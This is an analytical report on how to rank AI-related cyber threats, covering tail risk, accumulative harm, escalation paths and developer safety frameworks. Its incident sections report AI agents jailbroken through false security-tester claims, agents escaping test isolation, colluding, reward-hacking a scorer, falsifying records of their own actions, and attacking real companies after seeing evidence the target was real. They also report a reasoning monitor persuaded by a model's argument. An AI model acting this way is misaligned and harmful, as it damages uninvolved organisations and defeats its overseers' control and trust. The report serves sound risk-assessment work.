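A rare catastrophe can matter more than routine losses with the same expected total, most importantly because its damage may be irreversible. An annual loss of $100 billion is about 0.1% of world output, while $10 trillion is about 10%. A household that lives on $50,000 a year would hardly notice losing $50 every year, but a 1% chance of losing $5,000 might mean a 1% chance of losing its home. A society that lost 10% of its output could likewise suffer wars, hunger or political collapse that no later growth would undo. With cybercrime, by contrast, people get repeated chances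 to learn what works against it.

The rare event need not always take priority. There is a 90% chance that it won't happen in the next ten years, while cybercrime will certainly harm people in every one of those years. Someone who doubts the 1% estimate could reasonably prefer to prevent the losses that are already happening.

Insurance also works much better for frequent, separate losses. An insurer with thousands of customers can predict roughly how many will suffer a fraud this year and charge accordingly. It can't do that if everyone claims at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) argues that the global insurance market could survive a $200 billion cyber event, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years have cost more than that. A $10 trillion event would be 50 times as large.

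Expected loss also does not measure how harm is distributed. Small firms, poorly funded hospitals and organisations in developing countries may benefit less from AI defences than large companies do. Total expected loss could therefore fall while losses rise for the worst-protected victims.

Adding up financial losses leaves out some of the worst harm from scams. Lukosiute and colleagues cite United Nations estimates that criminals may be forcing about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Criminals might traffic fewer people if AI ran scams more cheaply than captives do, even while stealing more money, but they might traffic more if AI made each captive more productive.

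### When rare events dominate the average

Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. To look for this pattern, Henderson and colleagues used an AI model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. Using the number of victims as a stand-in for cost, they estimated that an event ten times as large is only about 5.5 times as rare.

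Suppose that cost follows the same pattern, and that a $1 billion event happens once a year on average.

| Size of event | Average time between events | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 year | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | 5.5 years | $1.8 billion |
| $100 billion | 30 years | $3.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | 166 years | $6 billion |

The average loss is about $12 billion a year, and half of it comes from the trillion-dollar event. Thirty years of records would have an 83% chance of containing no such event, and an average calculated from them would then probably be far too low. Adding a $10 trillion event every 915 years would nearly double the average again.

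Every further row would add more than the one before, so in theory the average is infinite. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), earlier studies of cyber losses found even heavier tails, in which an event ten times as large is only four or five times as rare. Real losses have a limit, since nobody can lose more than the world contains, but the average then depends mostly on where an analyst sets that limit. Heavy tails also make insurance harder to sell. *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) explains that full cover for such losses may cost too much, or be impossible if the expected loss is infinite.

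The pattern may not continue to such extremes. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event costing about $200 billion would happen once every 206 years on average, but with a standard deviation of 621 years. Two other curves that make huge events rarer fitted the claims about as well. People also react during an attack. While NotPetya was spreading, companies it hadn't reached limited the damage by shutting down their computers.

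Heavy tails could affect GovAI's $500 billion estimate too. Fewer than 80 of the companies that gave cost data to the British survey had 250 or more employees, but some British companies have over 100,000. The average could change a lot depending on whether the sample included one of these companies in a bad year.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

So far, the small losses and the disaster have been separate threats. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that small harms could also lead to the disaster. She distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI:

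- Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a goal that its makers gave it.
- Accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until some event triggers a collapse that it could have survived earlier.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people trust their governments and one another too little to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

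Kasirzadeh writes that a modest shock could be enough once society is fragile, but the shock in her example is far larger than the week-long American blackout that GovAI considered very hard to cause. Her scenario therefore does more to show how accumulated harm could make a disaster permanent than how small harms could cause one.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is true, but connections also help with recovery, because undamaged regions can send food, money and expertise.

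Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity makes the model more realistic. She proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She doesn't specify what the warning signs would be. Cybercrime is hard to measure even though its losses are counted in dollars, which suggests that these signs would be hard to find.

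The harms may also be hard to notice because no single event stands out. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this argument about everyday conversations with AI, where repeated small influences could do harm even if no answer broke a rule.

### How harms could make one another worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) similarly argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that these will interact to do much more damage together than they would separately. Bales argues that the combined damage could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales calls this a threat model, though it is really a risk model.

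The second step matters most for ranking, and Bales bases it mainly on society's limited capacity to respond. Suppose a city's emergency services can handle ten serious incidents a day. They could cope with six caused by cyberattacks or six caused by faulty AI systems, but if all twelve happened on the same day, two would go without help. An analyst who assessed each threat separately would find no unmet emergencies.

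Bales describes several ways AI could reduce this capacity. Dealing with one harm uses up money and staff needed for another. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Rich people may be able to protect themselves and so have less reason to act, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

Harms can also feed back into one another. Disinformation might make a government work badly, which raises unemployment, which makes people more receptive to disinformation. If every dollar of harm leads to another *r* dollars in the next round, and *r* is less than 1, then

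total harm = initial harm ÷ (1 − *r*)

An initial loss of $100 billion becomes $200 billion when *r* is 0.5 and $1 trillion when *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the harm keeps growing until something changes. Nobody has measured *r* for AI, and it would surely vary over time. But the formula shows why people who agree about each separate harm can still disagree widely about the total.

Bales thinks the catastrophe could be a lasting dictatorship, a world in which AI systems make the important decisions and people can no longer take back control, or an AI takeover that succeeds because society is too weak to resist. He claims only that these outcomes are plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on how things could go badly, and mostly sets aside the ways AI could strengthen defences or one harm could reduce another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation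 that prevents other harms. Focusing on bad outcomes is a sensible way to explore a danger, but it can't show how likely the danger is.

If the argument is right, the score for a routine threat should include its effect on the chance of disaster. Suppose the 20% rise in cybercrime also raised the yearly chance of the $10 trillion event from 1% to 1.1%. That would add $10 billion a year to the event's expected cost of $100 billion. An increase to 2% would double the expected cost. But nobody knows whether cybercrime has any such effect, or how large it would be.

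### Whether societies would adapt

The main objection to these arguments is that slow harms give people time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that harms in scenarios like Kasirzadeh's reinforce one another while hardly anyone fights back. But people have fought back before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so he doubts they would all decline in the same way.

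This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and argues that society gets worse at correcting itself as harms accumulate. But she doesn't show that this would happen faster than people could respond. Jedlička's point is that protests, new laws and better defences would lower *r* in the formula.

Cybersecurity offers some evidence that institutions can improve, since better defences put an end to the large worms that lone hackers used to release. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power also became safer as people developed standards and set up regulators. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that these examples don't show that institutions will improve enough or in time.

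Jedlička doesn't claim that adaptation will save everyone, and he warns of survivorship bias, since the people who study past crises belong to societies that survived them. He also thinks the reaction to AI could turn violent, replacing a slow decline with a sudden conflict. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to help society withstand shocks from AI as "uneven and largely untested". These efforts include screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks.

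Adaptation also depends on people noticing the harm. A worm that shuts down hospitals gets an immediate response, but burning fossil fuels was part of everyday life long before most people understood its effect on the climate. A 20% rise in cybercrime would be closer to the fossil fuel case. Each victim would notice a loss, and banks might tighten their checks on payments, but a government that waited for clear evidence that AI was responsible could wait for years.

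## How an ordinary breach could grow into large-scale harm

Small losses can add up over years, but a single break-in could also grow into something much larger. Most never do, because the attackers get what they came for or somebody shuts them out. A breach becomes a disaster only when several barriers fail in a row, so its ranking depends partly on how many barriers would remain afterwards.

An ordinary breach involving AI could grow into large-scale harm in three main ways. A flaw in widely shared software could spread to services that many people depend on, thieves could steal a model's weights and run it without safeguards, or an AI agent could carry out the break-in itself. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 got past the first barriers, but none led to large-scale harm.

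### A flaw in shared software

Thousands of companies may build their services on the same free software component. To cause large-scale harm through it, an attacker first has to find a flaw before the component's maintainers do, or slip harmful code into an update without their noticing. Maintainers can make this harder by checking their code with AI and protecting the accounts that publish updates. The attacker then has to reach many users before they install a fix. Installing updates quickly helps protect users from flaws, but it spreads harmful code faster if the update itself contains it.

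The affected computers also have to run something people can't easily do without, such as payments or hospital records. Companies can reduce that danger by keeping those systems separate from their other computers. Finally, the fallbacks have to fail. A hospital will suffer much less if it can work from paper records for a week.

Attackers have already managed the first step. According to The Next Web, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular open-source tools in March 2026. Google also caught an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and believes the attacker used AI to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. A worm would speed up this kind of attack, but attackers can reach many victims through shared software without one.

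### How cyber risk becomes systemic in finance

In finance, a risk is systemic when trouble at one institution or supplier can damage the whole system. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI could raise this risk. It is a July bulletin written for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Banks and payment systems rely on long chains of software and outside suppliers. Many use the same ones, so one flaw can expose many institutions at once. Banks also depend on one another. If a large bank can't send payments, other banks don't receive money they were counting on and may then struggle to make their own payments. Such disruptions can be hard to detect and reverse, and restoring yesterday's backup doesn't establish what each bank owes today.

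Aldasoro and colleagues also argue that firms may spend too little on finding shared flaws. Suppose 200 banks use the same program, and a thorough review would cost $1 million and save each bank an expected $50,000. No bank would pay for the review alone, but together they would save an expected $10 million, and each would pay only $5,000 if they split the cost. This is a good argument for supervisors to coordinate the search for flaws.

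AI also lowers the cost of attacking. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. If 1% of attacks succeed, an attacker who pays $7,500 per attempt must make $750,000 per success to break even. At $75 per attempt, the break-even amount falls to $7,500, so many more targets become worth attacking. But the cheapest models would probably succeed less often.

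Defenders can use the same models, but they have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore think AI could favour attackers even if both sides adopt it equally fast. Their data are inconclusive. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which makes Firefox safer but also suggests how many flaws attackers could have found. Researchers reported almost 20 critical flaws a day after 1 April 2026, up from about ten a day in 2022–25, but the count also grows with the software industry.

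The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, has similar concerns. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) lists common exposures and a "collapse of defensive time buffers" among the dangers. Besides coordinated searches, Aldasoro and colleagues recommend giving defenders access to the strongest models before attackers get them, and rehearsing the failure of a shared supplier. Rehearsals would be useful whether or not AI causes the failure.

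### Stolen model weights

Whoever copies a model's weights can run it on their own computers. The table sets out how a theft could lead to large-scale harm.

| What must go wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| A thief breaks into the developer's systems or recruits an employee | vetting staff and letting fewer of them reach the weights |
| The thief copies the files without anyone noticing | limits and alarms on data leaving the data centre |
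| The thief runs the model and removes its remaining safeguards | lack of chips or skill, which wouldn't stop a leading state |
| The thief, or someone who gets the model from the thief, uses it in a large attack | defenders who already have equally good models |

The second step is probably the best place to stop a theft, because the files are so large. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes in a month. If the thief could take no more than 20 gigabytes a day without setting off alarms, the copying would take 100 days, giving the developer more time to notice.

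Once a model is stolen, its developer can do very little to control how it is used. Many safeguards, such as filters and staff who watch for misuse, cover only models running on the developer's own servers. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief could retrain it.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), experts at a July 2025 roundtable thought many AI developers still had security more like that of a university or start-up than of an organisation guarding a national secret. Dean predicted in April 2025 that China would steal the leading American model in early 2027. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading company had access to sensitive research and that 0.5% of them, or five people, were compromised. He took the percentage from rough estimates of spying on the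 Manhattan Project. His forecast is part of a fictional scenario and is weak evidence about when a theft might happen, but it shows why stronger passwords wouldn't be enough.

A stolen model adds less danger if anyone can already download one that is nearly as good. The roundtable's participants still thought a theft could help groups that couldn't train such a model themselves. A state might steal a model for its own use and then lose control of it, just as the US National Security Agency lost control of the hacking tools behind the 2017 worms.

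People can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by collecting its answers and using them to train another model. Google has disrupted attempts to do this with its Gemini models. Unlike stealing the weights, this method produces an imitation of the model rather than the model itself.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

An AI agent might break into a system because someone tells it to, or because it goes beyond the task it was given. Either way, it has to get past the developer's safeguards, reach a real target, find a way in and do serious damage before anyone stops it.

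*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a case in which people directed the agent. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its Claude model against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers broke into a handful of them and stole passwords and internal data. Anthropic didn't estimate the cost.

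The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan.

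Other details make the campaign look less alarming. The hackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, and Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so people had to check its work. Anthropic also stopped the campaign by banning the accounts over about ten days, which it couldn't have done if the hackers had been running Claude from stolen weights.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that, according to Google's investigators, suspected criminals used a group of AI agents to take thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator's help. Two months before Anthropic detected the campaign, the experts at the roundtable had broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI was incremental, a view that now looks dated.

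### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It turned off some safeguards and ran the models as agents in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. The agents went beyond their task. They found a previously unknown flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

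According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents read 956 stored secrets within OpenAI. OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

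OpenAI said the attack was a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. It blamed reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, and training that had made the research model unusually persistent.

METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

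Many of the agents had received tasks that, by mistake, were impossible. They worked together to trick the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators checked contained small falsifications. That figure is approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable.

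OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Staff noticed agents exchanging messages and getting unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the internal network, but staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It fixed some flaws and resumed testing two days later. On 8 July, agents got online again. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

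During the breach, one agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the proposal was closed before the change reached any users. A harmful change to a platform that so many AI developers use could have spread widely through shared software.

### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic added a fourth on 9 September. One outside company built the tests in all four cases, and Irregular, a security testing company, ran the test environments for the first three. The models were told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they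 did.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model did much the same in May. Google confirmed this in September.

| Model | What it did | Damage | Once there were signs the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | took passwords, reached several hundred rows of data and deleted records | continued |
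| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database | continued |
| Anthropic research model | scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | broke into one company's application | eventually stopped |
| Google's Gemini | guessed passwords or used ones exposed online | entered three companies' systems | stopped |

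In the fourth Anthropic case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this case was no more severe than the other three.

On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company during a test. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised a full account after its investigation. Google's head of security engineering said that her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. OpenAI also disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests.

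Models from four competing developers therefore broke into real companies partly because the developers used the same supplier. Financial regulators worry about this kind of shared exposure. However, a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards.

In its July report, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In its September report, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

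Its researchers reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. When Mythos 5 was given clearer evidence that the environment was real, it acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the real incident but continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

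### One path as a chain of probabilities

Anthropic's figures can supply the first link in a rough calculation of how often such a test might lead to large-scale harm. Call the four steps *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(large-scale harm) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A*, *B*) × P(*D* | *A*, *B*, *C*)

Only the first probability in the table comes from data. The other three are hypothetical.

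| Step | What could stop it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *A*: a test run breaks into a real system | isolation from the internet; clear limits on targets | 0.0043% (6 of 141,006 runs) |
| *B*: many people depend on that system | better security at critical services | 1% |
| *C*: the agent disrupts it before anyone stops the attack | monitoring; a model that stops by itself | 5% |
| *D*: the disruption spreads or lasts | backups and other fallbacks | 5% |

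Multiplying these gives about a one-in-a-billion chance of large-scale harm per run. With a million runs a year, there would be about 43 break-ins and a 0.1% chance of large-scale harm. If that harm cost $100 billion, its expected cost would be about $106 million a year. If each ordinary break-in cost $500,000, the yearly total would be about $21 million. The rare disaster would rank first. But if the probabilities for *C* and *D* were each a third as high, its expected cost would fall to about $12 million and the ordinary break-ins would rank first.

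The incidents offer mixed evidence about *C*. The library's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, and Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems. But neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had noticed anything.

Even the first number is hard to apply elsewhere. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if about 700 attacked Hugging Face, the rate was at least 0.7%, more than 160 times Anthropic's. But those agents took part in one attack, not 700 separate break-ins. Similarly, four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company for the same reason. The rate also comes from hacking tests with some safeguards turned off. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of work, it found no further incidents as severe.

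Safeguards can also fail together. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. If such a monitor catches 90% of attacks overall but only 20% of those in which the model has convinced itself to continue, the 90% figure will badly understate the danger in this chain.

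### Ordinary intrusions or early evidence of something worse

On one reading, these were ordinary intrusions that caused small losses and had familiar remedies. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Irregular took this view of the Meta case, telling Reuters that it involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Anthropic's and Google's models mostly used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The developers had told the models to hack and had removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents, and it believes that properly isolating the models from the internet would have prevented all four.

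On the other reading, the incidents are early evidence of AI acting outside its bounds. An investigator of the Hugging Face breach, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that a future model could compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. A misconfigured internet connection does not explain the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which escaped through a previously unknown flaw, worked together on a large scale and attacked a target they recognised as out of scope.

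Which incident ranks as the worst depends on whether they are judged by damage or by the model's behaviour. In July, Anthropic judged the Opus 4.7 case the most serious of its first three by damage, because the model reached a company's data. By September, when it assessed the models' behaviour, it was most concerned about Mythos 5. A company that ranks threats by past losses would rank by damage, but a developer deciding whether a more capable model is safe to test would have good reason to rank by behaviour.

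The ordinary reading fits the Google case well, since Gemini used simple methods and stopped. It probably fits the Meta case too, although Irregular has an interest in describing its own mistake that way. It fits the Hugging Face breach badly. The Anthropic cases fall in between. Claude never coordinated with other agents, hid its actions or pursued a goal of its own, but Mythos 5 went to great lengths to continue an attack despite strong evidence that the target was real.

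Better isolation also can't prevent every incident of this kind, because some tests need the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests and found that they would take unsanctioned action against "real people and organizations", according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 was among the models that did so.

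The most important question is whether agents behave like this when nobody has told them to hack. Anthropic thinks that is unlikely in ordinary use. But in the earliest episode in OpenAI's account, an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open the files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal service to get online. The attempt failed and happened during training, so it provides little evidence of how often released models would do the same. Still, it is hard to attribute the attempt to an instruction to attack something.

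## How thresholds in company frameworks and laws decide which threats trigger safeguards

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training and isolated its models more strictly. Most security failures involving AI don't prompt such measures. Whether a threat does depends largely on frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' policies on which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards.

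A developer starts with a harm, such as a cyberattack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and works out what model capabilities would make it much more likely. Those capabilities define a capability threshold, and staff test new models against it. A model that crosses the threshold needs extra safeguards before release, and sometimes before further development.

The company handles other threats, including most of the breaches that practitioners rank, through its ordinary security staff and its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. If a retailer's assistant leaked customer records every week, the model behind it would be no closer to a threshold, because thresholds measure how capable a model is, and the leaks result from how easily it is tricked.

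OpenAI uses five criteria to choose the capabilities it tracks most closely. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, the company must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must meet the company's definition of severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

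The last two of OpenAI's criteria favour sudden disasters over slow losses. Criminals were already stealing money online in 2021, so a steady rise in fraud could count as new only because of its scale. Even so, OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as one of its three categories, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself.

### How three developers treat cyberattacks

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

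In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which Jackson and colleagues reviewed in January 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

The main table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could carry out sabotage from positions of trust, and the automation of research. It has no entry for cyberattacks. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

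| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | High and Critical | one level | none in the main table |
| Size of harm | thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "severe scale" | existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
| What crossing requires | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | safeguards that meet a target based on a safety case | does not apply |

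A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The entry for Google DeepMind's safeguards comes from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, April 2025), which describes the company's framework before version 3.0.

Dollar thresholds affect which threats trigger safeguards less than they seem to. The $1 billion harm threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is at least 200 times lower than the one in its Preparedness Framework. Yet OpenAI describes the second of the governance framework's three cyber tiers in much the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High level, and the third in almost the same words as its Critical level. A developer that adopted the $10 billion threshold GovAI has suggested would also need to identify which lesser capabilities could cause that much damage, or the new threshold would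 change very little.

Anthropic deals with cyber threats in other documents. Jackson and colleagues mention a separate compliance framework with tiers for AI-enabled cyber offences. The usage policy also covers some threats. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the company changed its rules and safeguards to stop people from using its models to find new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography. A threat outside the main table can still be serious, since such a break could expose bank transfers and private messages worldwide.

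### What the Berkeley reviewers criticised

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises from 2024. Six signatories, including Mistral AI, had not yet published a framework. Companies with cyber thresholds tended to look for similar abilities, such as exploiting unknown flaws or automating an attack from start to finish.

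The reviewers first criticised companies for concentrating too much on novel threats. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month, demanding as much as $500,000. A developer watching only for unprecedented attacks could miss this case, which was dangerous because one unskilled person could attack so many victims.

They also criticised yes-or-no thresholds and words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which a company can interpret as it likes. It is often unclear whether a threshold applies to the model alone or to the model in the hands of an expert, so a test with novices could miss what a skilled attacker would do with the same model.

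The most serious problem is probably the choice of baseline. Many companies compare a new model with AI models that are already available. Suppose a developer accepts a 10% increase in expected damage, and each new model adds 10% to the last one's level. After ten models, expected damage will be 2.6 times the original level, although the developer considered each increase acceptable. Developers can avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does for biological weapons with the tools available in 2021.

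A few companies set numerical thresholds. Magic, an AI start-up, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta's framework covers the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped this for unknown reasons.

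These numbers make a threshold easier to test, but they don't measure how much harm would follow. An attack that becomes ten times cheaper might happen ten times as often, or hardly more often if something other than money was limiting attackers. Jackson and colleagues therefore want companies to connect their tests to models of actual harm.

### One incident or many

SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so the combined harm from campaigns like the one against the 17 organisations could never qualify as a catastrophe under Californian law. New York's RAISE Act was initially broader. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, whether or not they came from a single incident. The harm did have to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that committed a serious crime without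 meaningful human intervention. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European Commission's code has no dollar figure for cyberattacks. OpenAI's compliance document, which follows the code, describes the risk as "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and mentions models that help attackers scale up. One campaign against thousands of companies could fit that description, but thousands of simple frauds might not, because they aren't sophisticated.

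| Source | Wording on scale | Could it cover many small attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than $1 billion from a single incident | no |
| RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it | at least $1 billion in damages | yes, if the model acted by itself |
| EU code | large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | yes, if they were sophisticated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | hundreds of billions of dollars | yes |
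| Google DeepMind | additional expected harm at severe scale | yes |
| Meta | widespread economic damage from scams | yes |

OpenAI gives an increase in the volume of existing attacks as one reason for its High threshold, and its definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single event. A 20% rise in cybercrime that lasted several years could therefore qualify as severe harm. Meta covers routine crime most explicitly, with a threshold for models that can run long scams from beginning to end for much less than the black-market price.

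Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" is the broadest of these phrases because it covers the total harm from attacks of every size. It is also the hardest to apply, because the developer would have to estimate how many attacks the model will cause and how much harm they will do.

All three sets of rules leave the capability thresholds to the developers. Under SB 53, legislators defined what counts as a catastrophe, but each large developer specifies its own thresholds and safeguards. Signatories to the EU code set their own risk tiers and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

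### RAND's security levels

Filters on a developer's servers can't stop misuse by someone who has stolen the model weights, so frameworks also cover weight security. Many refer to five security levels that RAND published in 2024, which correspond to its five classes of attacker.

| Security level | Should stop most attacks by |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | one to three people with about $10,000 |
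| SL3 | about ten professionals with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | leading hacking institutions in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | the top units of leading states in their highest-priority operations |

Security levels make a developer specify which attackers it expects to stop. A company at SL3 should be able to keep out most criminal gangs, but can't promise to keep out a state. The right level depends on the threat. If the main danger is that amateurs will misuse a model, theft by a leading state matters less, unless that state loses control of the weights or passes them on.

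Anthropic recommends that the whole industry aim for roughly SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons. The company says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations by itself. For its own models with this capability, it promises only to apply protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" standard to a wider range of uses.

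In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised employees from the attackers that ASL-3 security was meant to stop. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also reasoned that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the model private, but a single employee who published the weights would give everyone a copy without safeguards.

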